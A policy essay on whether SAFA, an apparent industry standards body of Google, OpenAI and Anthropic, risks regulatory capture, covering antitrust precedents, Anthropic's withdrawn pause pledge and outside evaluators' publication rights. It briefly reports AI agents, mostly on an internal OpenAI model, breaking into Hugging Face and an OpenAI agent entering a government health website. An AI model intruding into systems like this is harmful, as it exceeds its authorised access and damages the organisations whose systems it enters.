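Critics of SAFA say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to write the rules for frontier AI before anyone else can. The argument does not depend on bad motives, and it could hold even if everyone involved sincerely wants safer models. It has four premises:

1. Whoever drafts first fixes the definitions and the tests.
2. The drafters gain from terms they already meet.
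3. A working voluntary body makes a law less likely.
4. The body controls what outsiders learn.

### First drafts tend to last

After Enron, Congress took the job of setting auditing standards away from the accounting profession and gave it to the PCAOB. When the PCAOB began work in 2003, it needed standards at once, so it adopted the ones the profession had already written. It meant to use them only for a while, but twenty years later it was still replacing the profession's standards with its own.

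A regulator with a deadline will often copy an existing standard. By then companies have trained staff and built software around that standard, so changing it costs money. Something similar could happen in AI. The AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the British government, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to work with developers on good practice that "could later inform formal technical standards".

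Drafters can gain an advantage most easily in the definitions, because few people read them. Sarah Myers West, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI*, noted that OpenAI asked for regulation of artificial general intelligence, or of models above some threshold, and either wording excluded everything OpenAI was already selling.

Governments can also write bad definitions. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and report incidents, but Huijts explains in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that it generally excludes models a company uses only for its own research. About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran on an internal OpenAI model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. If SAFA defined a frontier model as one on sale to the public, its rules would also miss nearly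 all of those agents.

The best reply to the first premise is that someone with enough power can rewrite a first draft. FERC told NERC to improve 56 of its first 83 binding standards. In 1975, after finding gaps in the work of private securities regulators, Congress gave the SEC more power over their rules and penalties (Cato Institute, 2026). SAFA will also have competition, so a legislator in 2028 may have several drafts to copy from. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published principles for responsible development on 4 December, with the major AI companies present (Associated Press, *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles*, 2026), and Australia is writing a law.

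So the premise is strongest where no agency can send a draft back. That is SAFA's position for now.

### Hydrolevel: a rival on the committee

A boiler that runs low on water can overheat and explode, so it needs a device that cuts off the fuel. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote the safety code for boilers, and by the 1970s nearly every state had made it law. McDonnell & Miller had long dominated the market for these devices. Hydrolevel, a much smaller company, sold one with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer.

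John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues wrote to ASME asking whether a cut-off with a time delay was acceptable. The subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, had helped them word the letter. ASME's staff forwarded it to Hardin, who replied, as the procedure allowed, that a delay gave no positive assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device violated the code.

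Hydrolevel sued, and in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) the Supreme Court held, six to three, that ASME was liable under antitrust law even though it had gained nothing from the scheme. The majority thought ASME was best placed to stop its officials from misusing its reputation.

James needed only a letter on ASME letterhead interpreting the code, not a change to the code itself, and his rival could not easily rebut the letter. SAFA would have to answer many similar questions of interpretation. For example, a newcomer might test its model by a cheaper method, and an employee of one of SAFA's founders might sit on the panel that decides whether the method counts.

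A few years later steel companies went further. The National Fire Protection Association was about to vote on whether its electrical code should allow plastic pipe for wiring, a competitor to steel pipe. The companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that they were not immune from an antitrust claim.

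Companies that draft rules can also gain from them without cheating anyone. If a rule required every developer to run a $20 million testing programme before each release, a company with revenue of $20 billion that already ran one would pay nothing extra, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would have to spend half its revenue to test one release. The rule may be sensible, and the large company's engineers may have proposed it because it works, but it would still give their company an advantage.

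### Is SAFA a cartel?

Aidan Gomez thinks AI companies are writing their own terms. He runs Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to banks, telephone companies and defence ministries. The day after Amodei called for coordination among developers, Gomez published Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, in which he accused the biggest American developers of using fear to obtain a "cartel by any other name".

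He gives two precedents. In 1975 the SEC recognised three credit-rating agencies for its capital rules without publishing criteria for how another firm could qualify. It later recognised several others, but mergers had brought the number back to three by 2000, and those three later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis. In 1985 European car makers won an exemption from competition law by arguing that cars were so complex and dangerous that manufacturers needed to control who sold and repaired them.

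Gomez has a commercial interest in this, since Cohere would have to follow rules that its larger competitors wrote. But his examples show how a safety argument can protect established firms, and the record of the rating agencies shows that official approval can make the problem worse.

Whether SAFA would break American antitrust law depends on what its members agree to do. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp discusses the cases in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), published in his newsletter, The Monopoly Problem. About 600 private organisations set standards in the United States, and courts usually leave them alone. A challenger must show that the members have market power and that the standard actually limits competition. Hovenkamp thinks an agreement simply to slow innovation would have much less chance in court, because profit-maximising competitors cannot be trusted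 to choose the right amount of innovation.

SAFA's planned work on testing, incident reports and auditors therefore looks reasonably safe under antitrust law, provided it treats outsiders fairly. The coordinated slowdown that Amodei and Hassabis have discussed looks riskier. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat such a pact as an agreement to restrict output, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. One federal statute spares standards organisations from triple damages if they are open and balanced and allow appeals, but it does not cover the companies that take part in them.

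Official guidance would help, but there is little of it. The antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one when AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* examined the question later that year.

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law so that developers could discuss safety. According to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, saw no need for one, and several antitrust experts agreed that existing law already lets companies share information to prevent a catastrophe. The summary of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a much broader request to Congress and regulators for an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. *How to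 Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the whole request "a ruse".

An exemption for sharing warnings about threats would be easy to defend. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed one in July, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). But SAFA has no public overseer, and a wider exemption would weaken one of the few outside checks on how it treats other companies, the threat of a lawsuit like Hydrolevel's.

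Even when fully enforced, antitrust law addresses only half of the problem. It protects rivals that an unfair standard shuts out. But if the founders agree on a standard so weak that every developer can meet it, no rival is harmed, so nobody has much of a case.

The founders have an answer to the second premise. Hassabis proposed a review before each release, and Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases. Either would cost the leading companies money. The three companies also compete with one another, so a test designed to favour one would hurt the other two, although Google's stake in Anthropic makes this less reassuring.

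### How a voluntary rule can head off a law

The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled the third premise in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). To get a law passed, people have to organise, pay lawyers and lobby, while companies lobby against them. In the model, companies move first and can offer a voluntary rule good enough that pushing for a law is no longer worth the effort.

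Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public but would cost the public 4 to win, for a net gain of 6. If the companies offer a voluntary rule worth 6.1 to the public, the public does better to accept it. The companies also do better, because the voluntary rule costs them perhaps 7, while the law might have cost them 12, including their own lobbying.

The public still finishes slightly ahead, because people get a weaker rule than the law but keep the 4 they would have spent on the campaign. The companies had to offer something substantial only because the threat of a law was real. Maxwell and his colleagues found evidence for this in American data on toxic chemicals. Companies cut their releases more where membership of conservation groups was higher.

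The public can still lose in several ways.

The rule may turn out to be weaker than it looked. If people give up a campaign worth 6 for a rule that seems worth 6.1 but is actually worth 3, they lose 3. They may not find out for years, and by then the campaigners have moved on. Responsible Care's members told the public about their codes for a decade before researchers found that members were not cutting pollution faster than other companies.

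The law may also fail to pass. If spending 4 gives only an even chance of a law worth 10, the campaign has an expected value of 1, and a voluntary rule worth 1.1 is enough to stop it. This is close to the American position in 2026, with Congress deadlocked and the president opposed to legislation. Defenders and critics of SAFA could both be right, because it could be better than the likely alternative and still be worth only about a tenth of a proper law. Companies can also make the law less likely by lobbying against it.

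Another danger is that the companies need to satisfy only the people with the power to oppose them. If a voluntary body handled cybersecurity well, for example, the banks might lose interest in the Treasury's plan, and the people worried about engineered viruses would lose their richest ally.

Finally, the companies may take the rule back.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause development of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Many people in AI safety regarded this as the firmest promise any developer had made. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

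Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also had more trouble than it expected telling whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. It replaced the pledge with a promise to publish safety goals and regular risk reports.

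The reasoning is coherent, and it fits with Amodei's request seven months later that all the leading companies slow down together. But a critic of voluntary rules would also have predicted the change. The pledge was easy for Anthropic to keep in 2023, when its models were far from the thresholds. It became harder to keep as the models improved, and Anthropic was free to change it because it had written the pledge itself.

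Anyone who had thought the 2023 pledge made a law less urgent would have been left with neither the pledge nor a law. A joint body might do better, because a member that paused would know that its main rivals had to pause as well. But three companies under the same commercial pressure could also quickly vote together to loosen a rule.

### Has self-regulation prevented laws?

Self-regulation has delayed laws in other sectors. Congress left the rules for power companies voluntary for 37 years and let auditors review one another for 25. In both industries, the law came after a disaster had made it much easier to pass.

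Australia announced its mandatory rules six weeks after the White House Accord, despite AI companies' promises. On the same day, it published a review of how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website, with 18 recommendations, according to Piper Alderman. Governments are probably harder to reassure after an intrusion into their own systems.

In the United States, officials have treated an industry agreement as a step that should come before a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the companies and that their leaders should work out some standards with the government, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. This gives the third premise some support. But Congress had failed to pass an AI safety law long before anyone mentioned SAFA, so SAFA would deserve only a little of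 the blame if Congress still doesn't pass one.

The American states have been much more active, and critics worry that a weak national scheme could be used to pre-empt their laws, meaning that federal law would displace them. Paech (2026), in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, describes Washington as moving towards pre-empting state AI laws. Public Citizen (2025), a consumer group, told Congress that it was under pressure to pre-empt state laws and give developers broad immunity. Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* warned of "an industry-scripted federal standard" that would eclipse the states.

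Those warnings concerned legislation. Nobody appears to have tied SAFA, Hassabis's standards body or the White House Accord to displacing state laws, and a private body could not displace them anyway, since that takes federal authority. SAFA could still pose an indirect risk if it were running, because a company could cite it to Congress as evidence that the country already had a national standard and did not need separate state laws.

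### Who decides what evaluators may publish

Events in the autumn of 2026 tested the fourth premise. In September, Amodei said that evaluators working inside AI companies should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later that they should have "editorial independence".

In private negotiations, however, both companies were as late as 5 October seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators work.

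Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

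More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

On 15 October Anthropic announced terms for the testing non-profit METR. Six METR employees would have offices at the company and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto their findings, and METR can object to the redactions in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

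Other evaluators get less. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; redactions that the evaluator can publicly challenge |
| Third (METR) | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second tier |

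SecureBio, which is checking the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, started in the first tier. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards. An evaluator in that position knows that the company it is judging will decide whether to give it more freedom.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

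Companies have decent reasons for some secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so the company lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions instead. A report can say that a model helped design a pathogen without explaining how. Public control does not guarantee openness either. The White House has a voluntary system for reviewing models before release but, according to Scripps News, has not published how the reviews work or which models qualify.

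A company can influence an outside report even without a veto. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They had planned to spend two days there but needed six. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted some of the report, and the investigators changed its emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted that some of their decisions about what to write were shaped by a worry that, if they were too harsh, developers might not let outsiders in after the next serious incident.

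Employees may have a similar worry. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policy on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, a researcher who hears about the dismissals may hesitate to answer an evaluator's question.

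The terms improved a lot within a few weeks, and press attention and the researchers' letter probably helped. That counts against the strongest version of the fourth premise. But each company still chooses its evaluators and sets the terms they work under. SAFA plans to decide who may audit AI developers. It could make the right to publish a condition of its approval, or it could approve only auditors who don't ask for that right.

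### Critics who want different things

Many people oppose the companies' plans, but they would replace them with very different things.

Some want public regulation, including Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a former Treasury official. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency for technology companies in general, covering competition and personal data as well as AI safety (*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026). They regard a FINRA for AI as one more patch on laws that Congress wrote for other industries. Senator Bernie Sanders wants binding international rules (eNCA, *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount*, 2026).

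These critics also doubt that FINRA is worth copying. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, cites a consulting firm's finding that FINRA labeled no risky brokerages "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so, although at least 13 firms seemed to qualify. The consultants work for lawyers in securities disputes, so they are not neutral. But a former FINRA head of enforcement has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay its fines than to obey its rules.

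Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, understands the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one, along with independent audits.

Cohere and developers of open models mainly fear exclusion. In *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, Karadeglia and Lord (2026) report that Gomez says he wants guardrails and that they should come from the public and government in consultation with industry. A standards body that gave small companies a proper vote and charged them low fees would address much of his complaint, but it would not satisfy Sanders.

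Meta and Nvidia have opposed new rules altogether. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly phoned President Trump to advise against a standards body, and he argues that developers already have strong incentives to be careful (Fladgate). Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the recent warnings about AI "irresponsible". Nvidia sells the chips used to train AI models, so it would lose sales in a slowdown.

If these critics stopped SAFA but agreed on nothing else, the result would satisfy Meta and Nvidia but not Sanders and Steele.

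### The defenders' case

Defenders of self-regulation argue that Congress has failed for several years to pass an AI safety law and may not pass one before the next serious incident, while three companies could adopt a common incident report next month. Hovenkamp, a critic of cartels, thinks private or mixed standard-setting is more promising than legislation, because legislation has to satisfy too many interest groups and cannot keep up with rapid change.

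The companies also have the staff and computers that the government's testing centre lacks. Kahn reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes regulation, thought a private body had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. A plan that can win support from both Sacks and Altman has at least some chance of being adopted.

Defenders add that companies trying to avoid a law would be unlikely to ask for one. Amodei has called for binding legislation, and OpenAI supports a bill that would require developers to admit outside evaluators.

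A company risks little by supporting a law that Congress is unlikely to pass, so its behaviour when a bill is close to passing is better evidence of its position. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments to reduce the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. The next year Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a narrower California transparency bill, which passed. Critics who treat the companies as a single bloc overlook these differences.

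### Signs to watch for

Nobody outside the companies can observe their motives, but a standards body leaves other evidence. These signs would help to distinguish one that improves safety from one that mainly protects its founders:

- **Whether a founder ever fails.** If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all meet every standard on the first day, the body has probably written down what they already do. A useful body would soon publish a requirement that at least one of them had to spend money to meet.
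- **How it treats a rival.** Cohere or an open-model developer should be able to apply for an assessment, pay a fee in proportion to its size and appeal to someone who does not work for a competitor. Written interpretations should be public, with the names of the people who approved them.
- **Whether evaluators publish things that members dislike.** A single harsh report, followed by the same evaluator's return the next year, would be better evidence of independence than any clause in a contract.
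- **What members say about bills.** They might ask a legislature to make the body's rules binding, and keep asking when the bill comes to a vote. Or they might cite their membership as a reason to reject the bill or override the states.
- **How it loosens a rule.** Standards for a fast-moving technology will sometimes need loosening. It is a bad sign if the change comes just as the old rule is about to delay someone's release, and a better one if outsiders get the reasons in advance and have time to object.
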